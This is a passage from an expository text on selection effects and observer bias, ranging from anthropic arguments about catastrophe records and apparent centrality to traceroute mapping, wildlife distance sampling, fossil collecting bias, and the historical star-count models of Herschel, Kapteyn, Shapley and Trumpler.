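The same disagreement affects how people estimate the risk of natural disasters. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that the geological record leads people to underestimate how likely life-ending catastrophes are, because nobody survives a fatal one to read the record. Thomas tests this argument with an imaginary planet on which each generation faces a chance P of a supervolcanic eruption, and life survives each eruption with a known chance q.

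Suppose that P and q are both one half. In each generation, there is a 50 per cent chance of no eruption, a 25 per cent chance of an eruption that life survives and a 25 per cent chance of a fatal one. Survivors never find a fatal eruption in their past, so their record seems to understate the danger. They typically count eruptions in a third of past generations, although the true rate is a half.

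But a planet with so many eruptions would probably not have had survivors for long. The probability of a particular history of n generations with k eruptions, none of them fatal, is

(Pq)ᵏ × (1 − P)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = qᵏ × Pᵏ(1 − P)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

The factor qᵏ is the same for every value of P, so it cancels when the survivors compare two values. The remaining formula is the one for a biased coin that lands heads k times in n tosses, and it is highest when P = k/n. If survivors count 10 eruptions in 30 generations, their evidence favours a rate of a third over a rate of a half by about 5.5 to 1, the same as 10 heads in 30 tosses would.

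Thomas argues that the other authors corrected for only one of two effects that cancel out. They accounted for the observed rate tending to be too low given that life survived, but overlooked that survival is itself evidence that the true rate is low. In Kotzen's terms, they considered P(E | H and I) and neglected P(I | H).

### The odds against being in the middle

A hypothetical observer sees objects thin out so evenly on all sides that their apparent centre is no more than a tenth of the visible region's radius from the observer. One hypothesis is that the observer is near the middle of a real spherical cluster and sees all of it. The other is that objects are spread evenly through space and the observer has a short detection range.

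The volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius, so the central part, with a tenth of the radius, takes up (1/10)³ of the cluster. If the observer's position in the cluster is random, the chance of being that close to the centre is 1 in 1,000. Half of all random positions are more than 79 per cent of the way from the centre to the edge, and the view from there is clearly lopsided. In the uniform world, every observer seems to be at the centre, so the probability of a symmetrical view is about 1. The symmetry therefore favours the uniform world by 1,000 to 1.

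A map of a forest has only two dimensions, so the same reasoning gives 100 to 1. More precise data can give a much higher ratio. In a real cluster, the chance that an observer is within a hundredth of the cluster's radius from the centre is one in a million. Measuring the centre that precisely takes many objects, because their positions are randomly scattered. In an evenly filled sphere, about 200 objects will place the apparent centre within a tenth of the sphere's radius from the true centre 98 per cent of the time. Placing it within a hundredth as reliably takes about 20,000.

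To get the odds that the world is uniform, the observer multiplies the ratio of 1,000 to 1 by the odds they gave a uniform world before looking at the symmetry. An observer who already had good reason to think a cluster 100 times as probable as a uniform world should end up at 10 to 1 in favour of the uniform world.

A crowded cluster does not make the coincidence less surprising, because the evidence is that this particular observer seems central. With a thousand observers scattered at random, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one is within a tenth of the radius from the centre, but the chance that this one is remains 1 in 1,000. Using the crowd to explain the coincidence is like the mistake of a gambler described by the philosopher Ian Hacking. The gambler walks into a room, sees the dice come up double six and concludes that there have probably been many rolls already. Many rolls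 would make a double six at some point more likely, but the chance that this roll is a double six is 1 in 36, however many came before.

Bostrom's second chapter, *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology*, changes only the rule for admitting the gambler, who now has to wait outside until somebody rolls a double six. The dice look the same as before, but the gambler's reasoning is now sound. If there was to be only one roll that evening, the chance of getting into the room was 1 in 36. If there were to be a hundred, it was 94 per cent. Being let in therefore favours a hundred rolls over one by about 34 to 1.

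### If observers can live only at the centre

Observers might be like the gambler who has to wait outside. Suppose life needs crowded surroundings, and only the centre of the cluster is crowded enough. Every observer in the cluster is then at its centre, and the probability of seeming central rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1. If the uniform world is crowded enough for life everywhere, all its observers seem central too. The ratio of the two probabilities is then 1, so the symmetry is no evidence either way. The physicist Brandon Carter allowed for such cases when he wrote that our location is "necessarily privileged to the extent of being compatible with our existence as observers". Leslie (1983) calls this formulation classic in *Observership in Cosmology*.

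Kotzen's second factor also matters here. The ratio is exactly 1 only if the two worlds were equally likely to contain an observer at all. If life needs crowding and the uniform world is too sparse for it everywhere, the existence of any observer rules that world out. (Whether a world also gains support from having more observers is the question on which the self-indication assumption takes a side.)

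Smaller departures from random placement also matter. In the calculation, every cubic metre of the cluster had the same chance of containing the observer. But observers may be more likely to live where there are more objects, as astronomers live beside a star, and a cluster that thins out towards its edge has more of its objects near the middle. The table shows the results if each object is equally likely to be the observer's home and the density falls with distance r from the centre.

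| Where observers are in the cluster | Chance of being within a tenth of the radius from the centre | Ratio in favour of the uniform world |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely at any point in the volume | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 1 |
| On a random object, density falling as 1/r | 1 in 100 | 100 to 1 |
| On a random object, density falling as 1/r² | 1 in 10 | 10 to 1 |
| Only at the centre | 1 | 1 to 1 |

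Doubt about placement has a similar effect. Suppose somebody assigns a 99 per cent chance to positions in the cluster being random by volume, and a 1 per cent chance to observers arising only at its centre. The probability of seeming central is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 1.1 per cent, and the ratio drops from 1,000 to about 91. If the chance that observers arise only at the centre is 10 per cent, the ratio is about 10. The figure of 1,000 therefore depends heavily on the assumption about where observers live, and anyone who uses it against a real claim of centrality has to defend that assumption.

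### What a story can test

Thought experiments are good for testing rules of inference because the author decides what is in the pond and how the net works. A rule that gives the wrong answer when all the facts are known is unlikely to do better when some are unknown. Kotzen's example of the research assistant exposes a fault in Sober's rule because the right answer is obvious from the set-up. Thomas's example of the two anglers does the same for the idea that evidence is worthless whenever no other evidence was possible.

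The firing squad example is less conclusive because it relies on an intuition that Sober's defenders can reject. Kotzen concedes this and treats rejecting the intuition only as a disadvantage of their view.

Probabilities are harder to justify for the universe than for ponds. *The implementation, interpretation, and justification of likelihoods in cosmology* (2018) argues that likelihood arguments in cosmology have conceptual and formal problems serious enough to undermine their use. One well-known problem is that nobody can choose a point at random from an infinite space so that all regions of equal volume have the same chance. The calculation above avoids this problem because the cluster is finite and, in the uniform world, the observer's position makes no difference. It still needs an assumption about how observers are distributed in the cluster and a basis for the prior odds between the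 two worlds.

An observer can determine which of the two worlds is real by measuring the detection range, even imperfectly, but not by a thought experiment alone. Suppose a test for fog reports clear air 99 per cent of the time when the air is clear, and 1 per cent of the time when there is fog. One report of clear air cuts the 1,000-to-1 ratio in favour of fog to about 10 to 1. A second, independent report reverses it to about 10 to 1 in favour of a real cluster with the observer near its centre.

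## Simulations and surveys in which the answer can be checked

A person in a foggy forest has only their own map, but a programmer who simulates the forest knows where every tree stands and can compare this with the map a simulated walker would draw. The programmer can also remove the fog and change nothing else, to test whether the fog makes the walker seem central. Some field surveys allow a similar check, because researchers can count the same animals or plants in another way.

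### Rings around every observer

Astronomers usually map galaxies by redshift, the stretching of light that shows how fast a galaxy is receding. They divide this speed by the expansion rate H to get a distance. The distance would be exact if galaxies moved only with the expansion, but their neighbours' gravity also moves them. Any such motion towards or away from the observer puts a galaxy at the wrong distance on the map.

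In *The Bull's-Eye Effect* (1997), Praton, Melott and McKee simulated a two-dimensional universe in which gravity had gathered matter into clusters and walls. They worked out the redshift maps that two observers in different places would make with telescopes of limited sensitivity. The galaxies' true positions formed a fairly even pattern, but on each map they seemed to lie in curved walls that roughly circled the observer who made it.

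For example, suppose a wall of galaxies lies across the line of sight, 100 megaparsecs away, and H is 70 kilometres per second per megaparsec. Gravity pulls nearby galaxies towards the wall from both sides. A galaxy at 97 megaparsecs falls towards the wall at 140 kilometres per second, away from the observer, which adds 2 megaparsecs to its apparent distance. A galaxy at 103 megaparsecs falls in at the same speed, towards the observer, which subtracts 2 megaparsecs. The map therefore places the two galaxies 2 megaparsecs apart instead of 6, and the wall looks thinner and denser than it is.

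If the wall ran along the line of sight instead, galaxies would fall in sideways. This motion barely affects redshift, so the map would show the wall at about its true thickness. The map sharpens only walls that face the observer, and pieces of such walls in different directions look like parts of a ring. Galaxies also orbit at random within clusters, which smears each cluster along the line of sight and makes the walls facing the observer more conspicuous.

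The simulated telescopes had a brightness limit, so the number of galaxies they detected peaked at a certain distance. David Weinberg and James Gunn had noticed hints of circles in their own simulated maps and attributed them to this limit. When Praton and colleagues removed the limit, the rings remained. Restoring it made the rings near the peak distance stand out more. Suppressing the small clusters made the rings less striking but did not eliminate them. Reassigning the galaxies' velocities at random, which removed the infall, left only very weak hints of walls.

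In 1998 Melott, Coles and colleagues concluded in *The Bull's-Eye Effect as a Probe of Ω* that the rings came from the galaxies' motions, with "only very small additional contributions" from the brightness limit or the shape of the survey. Like the false centre that expansion produces, this one therefore doesn't depend on missing data. A more sensitive telescope would not expose it, because the rings, unlike a shell caused by faintness, would stay in place, and more would appear beyond them.

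Melott and colleagues wanted to use the rings to measure the density of matter in the universe, because more matter means faster infall. In a simple approximation, a redshift map exaggerates how far gravity has moved each galaxy along the line of sight by a factor of 1 + Ω^0.6, where Ω is the density of matter as a fraction of the critical density. At the critical density, gravity would only just fail to halt an expansion governed by matter alone. The factor is 2 if Ω is 1, and about 1.5 if Ω is 0.3. *Quantifying the Bull's Eye Effect*, by Thomas, Melott and colleagues, used three-dimensional simulations to compare the average gap between structures along the line of sight with the average gap across it. The ratio was close to 1 for the true positions, but differed from 1 in the redshift maps by an amount that depended on Ω.

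The simulations do not show how much of any real ring is an illusion. Praton and colleagues suggested that the effect might exaggerate the Great Wall, a huge sheet of galaxies that seems to form part of a ring around the Milky Way, though they did not doubt that there was a real structure underneath. Other astronomers had argued in 1996 that motions were not enhancing the Great Wall. Melott and colleagues replied that this would not refute the effect but would be evidence that Ω is low.

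### Observers who are not placed at random

Any observer in the bull's-eye simulation would have seen rings, but other measurements depend heavily on the observer's location. Hellwing, Nusser and colleagues (2016) studied this dependence in *Not a Copernican observer* using mock catalogues, which list what an observer at a chosen place in a simulation would record with a given instrument.

Their simulated universe was a cube about 3.7 billion light years wide, with some 5.5 million clumps of dark matter standing in for galaxies. They placed one set of observers at random and another in places like ours: a clump about as massive as the Milky Way, in a region of moderate density moving at around 620 kilometres per second, with a cluster like the Virgo Cluster some 55 million light years away. Only 290 candidates met every condition, compared with 772,543 without the cluster condition.

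Each observer measured statistics of galaxy motions, such as the average speed at which pairs of galaxies a given distance apart approach each other. When the catalogues reached only 370 million light years, the results of the observers in places like ours typically differed from those of random observers by 50 to 200 per cent, depending on the separation of the pairs. Hellwing and colleagues concluded that a survey needs to reach about 740 million light years to remove the effect, although some of their statistics still differed by more than one standard deviation at 930 million.

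The comparison also showed that the nearby cluster was the cause. Observers who met every condition except the one about the cluster got almost the same results as random observers for pairs up to about 250 million light years apart. A cluster's gravity pulls on the galaxies around it, and a shallow catalogue made near a cluster contains mostly those galaxies.

Hellwing and colleagues also tested the effect of a survey missing galaxies at random. Keeping only one clump in a hundred made the results more scattered but left the averages essentially unchanged. Random losses are therefore much less harmful here than a short range, which limits the data to one neighbourhood.

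The mock catalogues contained no measurement errors, so they show the effect of location and depth without Malmquist bias. A real survey would be affected by both. The size of the correction also depends on how closely the simulated universe resembles the real one.

### Mapping the internet from a few computers

A detection range can also be a number of steps in a network. The internet consists of routers, machines that pass data to each other along links. Nobody can look up all the links, so researchers map them with traceroute, a program that reports the routers on the path from one computer to another. Each source needs its own measuring equipment, but destinations are plentiful, so a typical map combines paths from a few sources to many destinations.

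In 1999 Michalis, Petros and Christos Faloutsos argued from such a map, of fewer than 4,000 routers, that the internet's link counts follow a power law. The number of routers with k links falls as a fixed power of k, so most routers have few links and a few hubs have very many.

Lakhina, Byers and colleagues (2002), in *Sampling Biases in IP Topology Measurements*, tested the method on a network they built. They linked 100,000 simulated routers at random, with an average of 15 links each. Link counts in such a network stay fairly close to the average, so it has no hubs. They then traced the shortest paths from one source to 1,000 destinations. The link counts on the resulting map seemed to follow a power law. Using five or ten sources did not restore the true pattern.

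The distortion came from links missing from the map. It did not come from shortest paths favouring well-connected routers, because the routers on the map had ordinary link counts when Lakhina and colleagues looked them up in the full network. All the paths start at the source, so together they use nearly all its links. The paths then spread out, and a router several steps away may lie on only one of them, in which case the map shows only the links that path uses to enter and leave the router. The map showed most of a router's links only at the source and, with enough destinations, one step away from it.

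In 2005 Achlioptas, Kempe and colleagues, in *On the Bias of Traceroute Sampling*, proved that the same thing happens even when every router has exactly the same number of links. Their result covers large random networks and a map made from one source to every other router. If each router has ten links, their formula predicts this map:

| Links shown on the map | Share of routers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 71% |
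| 2 | 9% |
| 3 | 5% |
| 4 to 9 | 14% |
| 10 | 1.4% |

The map is a tree, with just enough links to join all the routers, so it shows an average of two of each router's ten links. The few routers that appear with all ten look like hubs, although they are no better connected than the rest.

This bias hides links but does not invent them. For randomly linked networks, Clauset and Moore found in *Traceroute sampling makes random graphs appear to have power law degree distributions* that the false power law continues only up to about the true average number of links. So if a router appears on a map with hundreds of links, the bias is not a good explanation for them, although the map misrepresents how other routers compare.

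Lakhina and colleagues proposed two tests for maps of networks whose true shape is unknown. The first is whether the best-connected routers are close to the sources, since in an unbiased map they should be scattered throughout. The second is whether link counts near the sources are distributed differently from those further away. The map the Faloutsos brothers used failed both tests, as did a later one with 228,263 routers. A third map, made from eight sources, passed the first test and gave an unclear result on the second.

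A simulated network with real hubs also failed both tests when Lakhina and colleagues mapped it from a few sources. Failure therefore suggests that a map is unreliable, but it does not show that the internet lacks hubs.

Researchers later disagreed about how many sources are enough. According to *Bias reduction in traceroute sampling* (2007), later simulations led some to believe that the bias could safely be ignored with enough sources, at least when deciding whether a network has hubs. Achlioptas and colleagues were more cautious, and pointed to experiments on networks with real hubs in which the number of sources needed grew in proportion to the average number of links. They also did not know whether the true link counts could be recovered from a biased map.

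### Counting birds from random points

Ecologists can often choose their viewpoints at random, which is difficult for people mapping the internet. In distance sampling, they may stand at random points instead of walking along lines, and record the distance to each bird they detect.

A thin ring of fixed width around an observer has an area proportional to its radius r. If observers stand at randomly chosen points, the average number of birds at distance r is therefore proportional to r, even if the birds cluster. The average number detected is proportional to r·g(r), where g(r) is the probability of detecting a bird at distance r, so dividing the counts by r gives the shape of g. If observers never miss a bird right beside them, then g(0) = 1, which sets the scale.

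Suppose that g(r) = exp(−r²/2σ²) and the true density is D. The expected number of birds detected from each point is

D × ∫ 2πr·exp(−r²/2σ²) dr = D × 2πσ²,

with the integral running from zero to infinity. The quantity 2πσ² is called the effective area, because an area of that size contains as many birds, on average, as the observer detects. With σ = 50 metres it is 15,708 square metres, or about 1.57 hectares. Twenty points cover an effective area of 31.4 hectares, so 126 detections imply about 4 birds per hectare.

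A circle with the effective area has a radius of about 71 metres. The teaching slides *Point transect sampling* (2023) explain that observers detect as many birds beyond this distance as they miss within it. In the example, both numbers are about 46.

The surveyor can estimate σ from the detected birds. For this detection function, their squared distances average 2σ², so an average of 5,000 square metres gives σ = 50 metres. If the detections are independent, the count and the estimate of σ² each have a standard error of about 9 per cent, and the density calculated from them has a standard error of about 13 per cent, or 0.5 birds per hectare.

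The calculation would go wrong if the surveyor put all 20 points beside bird feeders. Suppose the density of birds falls with distance from each feeder along the same bell-shaped curve as detection, with σ = 50 metres. The recorded density, ρ·g, then follows a narrower bell-shaped curve with σ of about 35 metres. If the surveyor attributes the whole decline to poor detection, they will calculate an effective area of 0.79 hectares. The resulting density estimate is correct for the ground right beside the feeders but may be far too high for the wood as a whole.

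The slides report a simulation in which the true density was 1. Over 1,000 repetitions with every assumption satisfied, the average estimate was 1.003. When the simulated surveyors ignored birds outside the boundary of the study area, the average fell to 0.95. Discarding detections beyond 80 metres brought the average back up to 0.996 but made individual estimates more variable.

They also describe a check on real birds. In 2006 the statistician Stephen Buckland published a comparison of survey methods on 33 hectares of woodland and parkland on a Scottish estate. One was territory mapping, a laborious method in which observers plot the territories that birds defend. The others were line surveys and three kinds of count from 32 points. Two of these counts are shown below, the five-minute count and the snapshot count, which recorded where the birds were at a single moment.

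| Species | Territory mapping (per hectare) | Five-minute counts | Snapshot counts | Line surveys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaffinch | 0.75 | 1.03 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Great tit | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Robin | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Wren | 1.30 | 1.29 | 1.02 | 1.07 |

The 95 per cent confidence intervals from the snapshot counts and the line surveys include the territory-mapping figure for all four species. The five-minute counts gave nearly three times as many great tits as territory mapping did, and their interval excludes the mapped figure. A likely reason is that birds flew into range during the five minutes. Random placement does not prevent this error, because the birds' movement changes the distances that the observer records. The intervals are wide, so the comparison could detect only large errors.

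### Surveys along roads

Counting from random points is often impractical, so many surveyors count animals from a vehicle, although density may change with distance from the road. *Point Transect Sampling Along Linear Features* (2010) used simulations and a survey of Irish hares in Northern Ireland, and concluded that analyses that ignore this change can be badly wrong.

Every spring, wildlife officials in Iowa count deer with spotlights from gravel roads. These counts alone cannot show how strongly the deer avoid roads. To get a separate view, Delaney, Harms and Dinsmore (2025), in *Method matters*, flew a drone with a thermal camera over 41 sites next to such roads and found 1,043 deer over 12 nights.

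There were fewer deer than expected within about 20 metres of the road, and more than expected at around 80 metres. The excess at 80 metres might be due to chance or to deer that had moved away from the road. Over the full 810 metres, density declined only slightly with distance. The roadside counts can therefore give a reasonable idea of density further away, if the analysis allows for deer avoiding the road.

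The drone also showed that almost all the deer were in the open at night in early April, but two weeks later about half were in woodland, where people with spotlights could not see them. In the roadside counts, this shift would look like a fall in the number of deer, and no detection function based on distance would correct the error.

Delaney and colleagues assumed, but could not confirm, that the drone detected every deer. They also needed landowners' permission to fly, so they could not choose their sites at random. They suggested checking the drone itself by flying it over deer fitted with radio tags.

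### Records centred on the searcher's base

Most records of plants and fossils don't come from planned surveys. People search where they live, where they can travel and where earlier finds make them hope for more. The recorded finds can therefore be densest around the searchers' base, even though nobody's view was limited on any given day.

Moerman and Estabrook (2006), in *The botanist effect*, compared the number of flowering plant species reported from American counties that have universities with the numbers from neighbouring counties. The university county almost always had more. If each university county had six neighbours, and all seven counties were equally likely to have the longest list, the university county would come first about one time in seven. According to slides by the botanist Justin Williams, *Piecewise Regression Analysis Establishes a Breakpoint for the Botanist Effect*,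 the comparison covered 80 herbaria (collections of dried plants).

Comparing adjacent counties helps because they usually have similar climates, but it does not rule out every other difference. A university might stand in an unusually varied landscape, or a town might bring in foreign plants. Moerman and Estabrook considered several explanations and concluded that the main one was the presence of botanists, who had searched harder close to home. A more direct test would be to search the neighbouring counties equally hard.

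*Mapping Biodiversity Through Time and Space* (2026) examined records of the pea family in Mozambique and found that plant collectors were less likely to have taken specimens further from roads and harbours. Some lowland and inland regions have few records, and it is hard to tell whether they have few species or have had few visitors. *Documenting biodiversity with digital data* (2025) compared herbarium specimens with sightings from iNaturalist, a website where members of the public post photographs of wildlife. Both sets of records were clustered, and the larger set in each area was more clustered. The researchers took this as a sign that people often add new records close to old ones. If so, waiting for more data may do little to fill the gaps.

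Fossil hunters have less choice about where to look, because they need rocks of the right age that have survived and lie within reach. *Spatial sampling heterogeneity limits the detectability of deep time latitudinal biodiversity gradients* (2021) tests the effect of this limit using simulated worlds in which the number of species changes with latitude in a known way. The researchers kept only the places where palaeontologists have collected fossils. For most of the periods studied, these places are concentrated between 30 and 45 degrees north. A band this narrow gives little information about a trend from the equator to the poles, just as a small circle of visible trees gives little information about a slope across a forest.

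The early human fossil record is similarly concentrated. Many of the oldest fossils of hominins (humans and their extinct close relatives) come from the eastern branch of the East African Rift, a long valley system that covers about 1 per cent of Africa. This area exposes fossils unusually well, so their abundance there does not show that early hominins mainly lived there.

Early hominins can't be counted directly, so Barr and Wood (2024), in *Spatial sampling bias influences our understanding of early hominin evolution*, used living mammals, whose ranges are known. For 106 kinds of mammal found in the rift, they compared conditions there with conditions across the animal's whole range. The rift was not a representative sample for nearly all of them. On average it made up 1.6 per cent of a species' range, according to George Washington University's *Fossil hotspots in Africa obscure a more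 complete picture of human evolution* (2024). Barr and Wood also compared monkey skulls from the rift with skulls of the same groups from elsewhere in Africa. The rift skulls showed less than half of the total variation in shape.

Someone who knew these monkeys only from the rift would therefore underestimate how varied they are. The rift also runs from north to south, so its fossils are poorly suited to showing how body form varies from east to west across the continent.

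A comparison with living mammals shows how much a sample from the rift can miss, but not what it has missed about hominins, which may have had smaller ranges or different habitats. *Fossil record biases skew inferences of mammal trait evolution* (2026) refines the comparison by passing living mammals through simulated filters for suitable sediments, body size, range size and the places where people have already found fossils. The most useful new evidence about hominins would be fossils from outside the rift. Barr is one of the few people who look for them there, in places where the geology makes success much less likely.

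## Star counts that put the Sun near the centre of the Milky Way

The Sun lies about 8.2 kiloparsecs (8,200 parsecs, or roughly 27,000 light years) from the centre of the Milky Way. Course notes from the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, give the disc of stars a diameter of about 30 kiloparsecs, so the Sun is a little over halfway from the centre to the edge. But the best-known attempts to map the stars by counting them, in 1785 and in the early 1920s, both put the Sun near the middle. Astronomers have since established the Sun's position by other means, so we can work out where the counts went wrong and by how much.

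### Herschel's sounding line

William Herschel counted the stars visible through his telescope in more than 600 parts of the sky, according to Penn State's *The Shape of the Milky Way from Starcounts*. Each field of view was 15 arcminutes across, about half the width of the full Moon. Where stars were sparse, he averaged ten or more neighbouring fields. His counts ranged from less than one star per field to 588.

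In *On the Construction of the Heavens* (1785), Herschel turned star counts into distances by assuming that the stars are "nearly equally scattered" and that his telescope reached the last of them. A field of view is a narrow cone with its tip at the observer. A cone twice as long has eight times the volume, so if stars fill space evenly, their depth grows as the cube root of the number counted. His formula for the depth, in units of the distance to Sirius, was n = ∛(B²S), where S is the count and B, which depends on the width of the field, was about 458. A count of 588 gives a depth of about 500 units, and a count of 5 gives about 100.

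The high counts came from the band of the Milky Way, and counts often fell below 5 in directions at right angles to it. Herschel's map therefore showed a flattened, branching slab of stars. He marked the Sun with a large star "near the middle".

The method treats anything that hides stars as an edge. An even fog would therefore make the system look like a sphere centred on the observer, and a patch of fog would make a dent in its boundary. In Scorpius, Herschel's counts rose to 17.1, dropped suddenly to between 0.5 and 1.8, and then rose to 41.1. His table gives the corresponding depths as about 150 units, between 46 and 72, and about 200. He suspected that the missing stars had gathered into a rich cluster at the edge of the gap. In 1930 the astronomer Robert Trumpler reported that most astronomers attributed nearly starless patches like this to clouds of obscuring matter.

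Herschel imagined an observer inside a large system of stars. The observer's "sight will be so confined" that he takes the small part he can see for "the whole contents of the heavens", until a better telescope shows him his mistake. Herschel thought he was no longer making this mistake himself, for two reasons. A telescope that showed 588 stars in one direction would have shown as many in others if they were there. And if the stars had continued far beyond those he could count, their combined light would have produced a milky glow behind them, which he did not see. Dust undermines both arguments, because it can be thicker in one direction than another, and it dims the glow along with the stars.

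Herschel later gave up the claim, conceding in *Astronomical Observations and Experiments Tending to Investigate the Local Arrangement* (1817) that his telescope had not reached the far side of the Milky Way and that a larger one would only move the uncertainty further out. By then he also had reason to doubt that brightness indicated distance. Paul (1985), in *Kapteyn and Statistical Astronomy*, notes that Herschel knew of pairs of stars that orbited each other, and so were at the same distance, but differed in brightness.

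### Kapteyn's model

Jacobus Kapteyn, a Dutch astronomer who had no telescope of his own, persuaded observatories around the world to photograph 206 small areas spread evenly over the sky. He replaced Herschel's assumptions with measurements where he could.

The hardest step was finding distances. Astronomers can measure the distance to a nearby star from its parallax, the slight shift in its apparent position as the Earth goes round the Sun, but for most stars the shift was too small to detect. The Sun's motion provided a longer baseline. According to van der Kruit (2014), in *Lessons from the Milky Way*, the Sun travels about four times the Earth–Sun distance every year relative to nearby stars, so they appear to drift across the sky, the nearer ones faster. Each star also moves on its own, so the drift gives only average distances for groups.

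Kapteyn sorted stars by apparent brightness and rate of drift across the sky, and estimated the average distance of each group. He used brightness and distance to calculate luminosity, then worked out how many stars of each luminosity a given volume near the Sun contains. If the same mixture of stars exists everywhere, he could use counts of ever fainter stars to work out how the density changes further out. He also assumed that space is transparent, and he treated density as a function of distance from the Sun, as though the Sun were at the centre.

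In 1920 Kapteyn and his former student Pieter van Rhijn published the result. In the plane of the Milky Way, star density fell to about 60 per cent of its local value at 600 parsecs from the Sun, 20 per cent at 1,600 and less than 1 per cent at 9,000. In *First Attempt at a Theory of the Arrangement and Motion*, Kapteyn (1922) simplified this into nested ellipsoids, each about five times as wide as it was thick.

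He thought it "infinitely improbable" that the Sun was exactly at the centre, so he estimated how far away it could be. He calculated that if the Sun were 1,500 parsecs from the centre, the star density averaged over all directions in the plane would more than double over the first 1,500 parsecs from the Sun, because the view in one direction would pass through the crowded middle. If the Sun were 500 parsecs from the centre, the initial rise would be small enough to miss. The observed density fell from the start, so he concluded that the Sun was less than 700 parsecs from the centre.

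The other limit came from the motions of the stars. In 1904 Kapteyn had announced that they move in two streams, which pass through each other at about 40 kilometres per second. He now interpreted these as two groups circling the centre in opposite directions. In his model, stars close to the centre circle more slowly, and at less than 600 parsecs they would be too slow to account for the streams. He placed the Sun 650 parsecs from the centre, between the two limits.

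This barely reduced the coincidence that troubled him. Adding up the stars in his table shows that only about one in 80 would lie as close to the centre as the Sun did.

### Thinning stars or dimmed light

Astronomers had known for decades that faint stars are scarcer than they would be if stars were spread evenly through endless space. Brightness is measured in magnitudes, and a star one magnitude fainter than another gives us 10^0.4, or about 2.5, times less light. Light weakens with the square of distance, so a star that looks one magnitude fainter than an identical star is 10^0.2, or 1.585, times as far away. In an example from Durham University lecture notes, a star like the Sun appears at magnitude 9 from 69 parsecs and at magnitude 10 from 110. Volume grows as the cube of distance, so each extra magnitude multiplies the volume in which such stars can be seen by 10^0.6, or 3.98. If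 stars of one luminosity are evenly spread through clear space, each magnitude interval should therefore contain 3.98 times as many of them as the one before. The ratio is the same for every luminosity, so it also holds for any mixture.

The real counts rise more slowly than they would if stars were evenly spread through transparent space. Trumpler explained in *Absorption of Light in the Galactic System* (1930) that either the stars thin out with distance, or something dims their light, or both. Counts alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, because both thinning and dimming reduce the number of stars seen. But in 1919 the astronomer Jacob Halm used counts over the whole sky to calculate how much extinction would explain the slower rise if the stars did not thin out at all, and got 2.1 magnitudes per kiloparsec.

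If extinction were strong enough to hide most of the distant stars, the fair number we still see would mean that the true density of stars rises with distance in every direction. The Sun would then sit at the emptiest point in its surroundings. Kapteyn raised this objection in 1904 against the American astronomer George Comstock, who had argued for very strong extinction. Van der Kruit (2015), in *Extinction*, says that Kapteyn found it difficult to accept such a preferred position for the Sun.

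The argument also works in reverse, because if there is no extinction, the Sun is at the most crowded point. In 1909 Kapteyn found signs that distant stars are redder than similar nearby ones, as they should be if fine particles scatter blue light more than red. Van der Kruit converts Kapteyn's figures to about 1 magnitude of dimming per kiloparsec in photographs, which were most sensitive to blue light, and considers this close to the modern value. Paul writes that Kapteyn suggested some extinction at the time to avoid a universe centred on the Sun. By 1915 Kapteyn had changed his mind, and told the American astronomer George Ellery Hale that "we have to admit" that the solar system is in or near the centre of the universe, or at least of some local grouping.

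A preference for an ordinary location can therefore rule out extremely low and extremely high extinction, but many values remain in between. Astronomers needed to measure the extinction itself to choose among them.

### Shapley's clear view and distant centre

Kapteyn changed his mind about reddening mainly because of a measurement that was accurate but unrepresentative. In 1916 Harlow Shapley, an astronomer at Mount Wilson in California, published the colours of 1,300 stars in Messier 13, a globular cluster (a dense ball of many thousands of stars). He put the cluster at least 10 kiloparsecs away; the modern distance is 6.8 kiloparsecs (van der Kruit 2024, *Pannekoek's Galaxy*). If Kapteyn's estimate of the reddening had been right, even the bluest stars should have appeared about 2.5 magnitudes redder than they really were. Instead, their colours were much like those of stars near the Sun.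 Shapley allowed at most 0.1 magnitudes of reddening over 10 kiloparsecs, or 0.01 magnitudes per kiloparsec, and concluded that space is practically transparent.

Shapley mistakenly spread the reddening over the whole distance to the cluster. Trumpler later concluded that the dust forms a thin sheet along the plane of the Milky Way, probably no more than a few hundred parsecs thick. Light from a cluster well above the plane therefore passes through only a few hundred parsecs of dust on its way to us. At Trumpler's rate of 0.32 magnitudes of reddening per kiloparsec, 300 parsecs of dust would redden the stars by about 0.1 magnitudes, the most Shapley had allowed. His observation therefore fits a dusty Milky Way as well as a clear one.

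Other globular clusters would have been little help, because practically none are visible close to the plane. The dust hides most of the clusters whose light would have revealed it, and the visible ones have a fairly clear line of sight. This is also a selection effect, and it made the detection range seem longer than it was.

Shapley found a different centre by looking above the plane, where the view is clear. He estimated distances to the globular clusters, largely from pulsating stars whose luminosity he thought he knew. He found that the clusters fill a roughly ellipsoidal region centred about 20 kiloparsecs away, towards the constellation Sagittarius. If the clusters mark out the whole system, the Sun is far from its centre. Dust spread evenly around the Sun could hide distant clusters, but it would not concentrate the visible ones on one side of the sky.

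Kapteyn and van Rhijn disputed Shapley's distances to the clusters. Some pulsating stars near the Sun drift quickly across the sky, which suggested that they were close and therefore intrinsically faint. If the pulsating stars in the clusters were equally faint, the clusters would be eight to ten times nearer than Shapley thought. Shapley was right that the cluster stars were luminous, but he overestimated the distance to the centre by a factor of about 2.4, while Kapteyn's figure of 650 parsecs was too small by a factor of about 13. Van der Kruit attributes some of Shapley's error to extinction, since many of the clusters lie fairly close to the plane.

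In 1926, four years after Kapteyn's death, his student Jan Oort told an audience in Leiden that extinction was the least contrived way to reconcile the two systems. A year later, Oort found from the motions of stars that the Milky Way rotates about a distant point, in the direction of longitude 323° in the coordinates then in use. Shapley's clusters had given 325°, while Kapteyn's centre was at 77°.

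### Trumpler's 100 clusters

Trumpler found a way to measure extinction in the plane of the Milky Way, where Kapteyn's model depended on space being clear. He used open clusters, loose groups of stars mostly within 100 parsecs of the plane, and estimated the distance to each of 100 clusters in two ways.

The first distance estimate used the brightness of a cluster's stars. A star's spectrum shows roughly what type of star it is, and so how luminous it should be. Comparing this with its apparent brightness gives a distance, if nothing has dimmed the light. The second estimate used the cluster's apparent size. Trumpler sorted the clusters by how many stars they had and how strongly the stars were concentrated towards the centre, and assumed that clusters of the same kind have the same average diameter wherever they are. A cluster that looks half as wide as another of its kind is then about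 twice as far away. Dust doesn't affect this comparison much, because it dims a cluster without making it look smaller.

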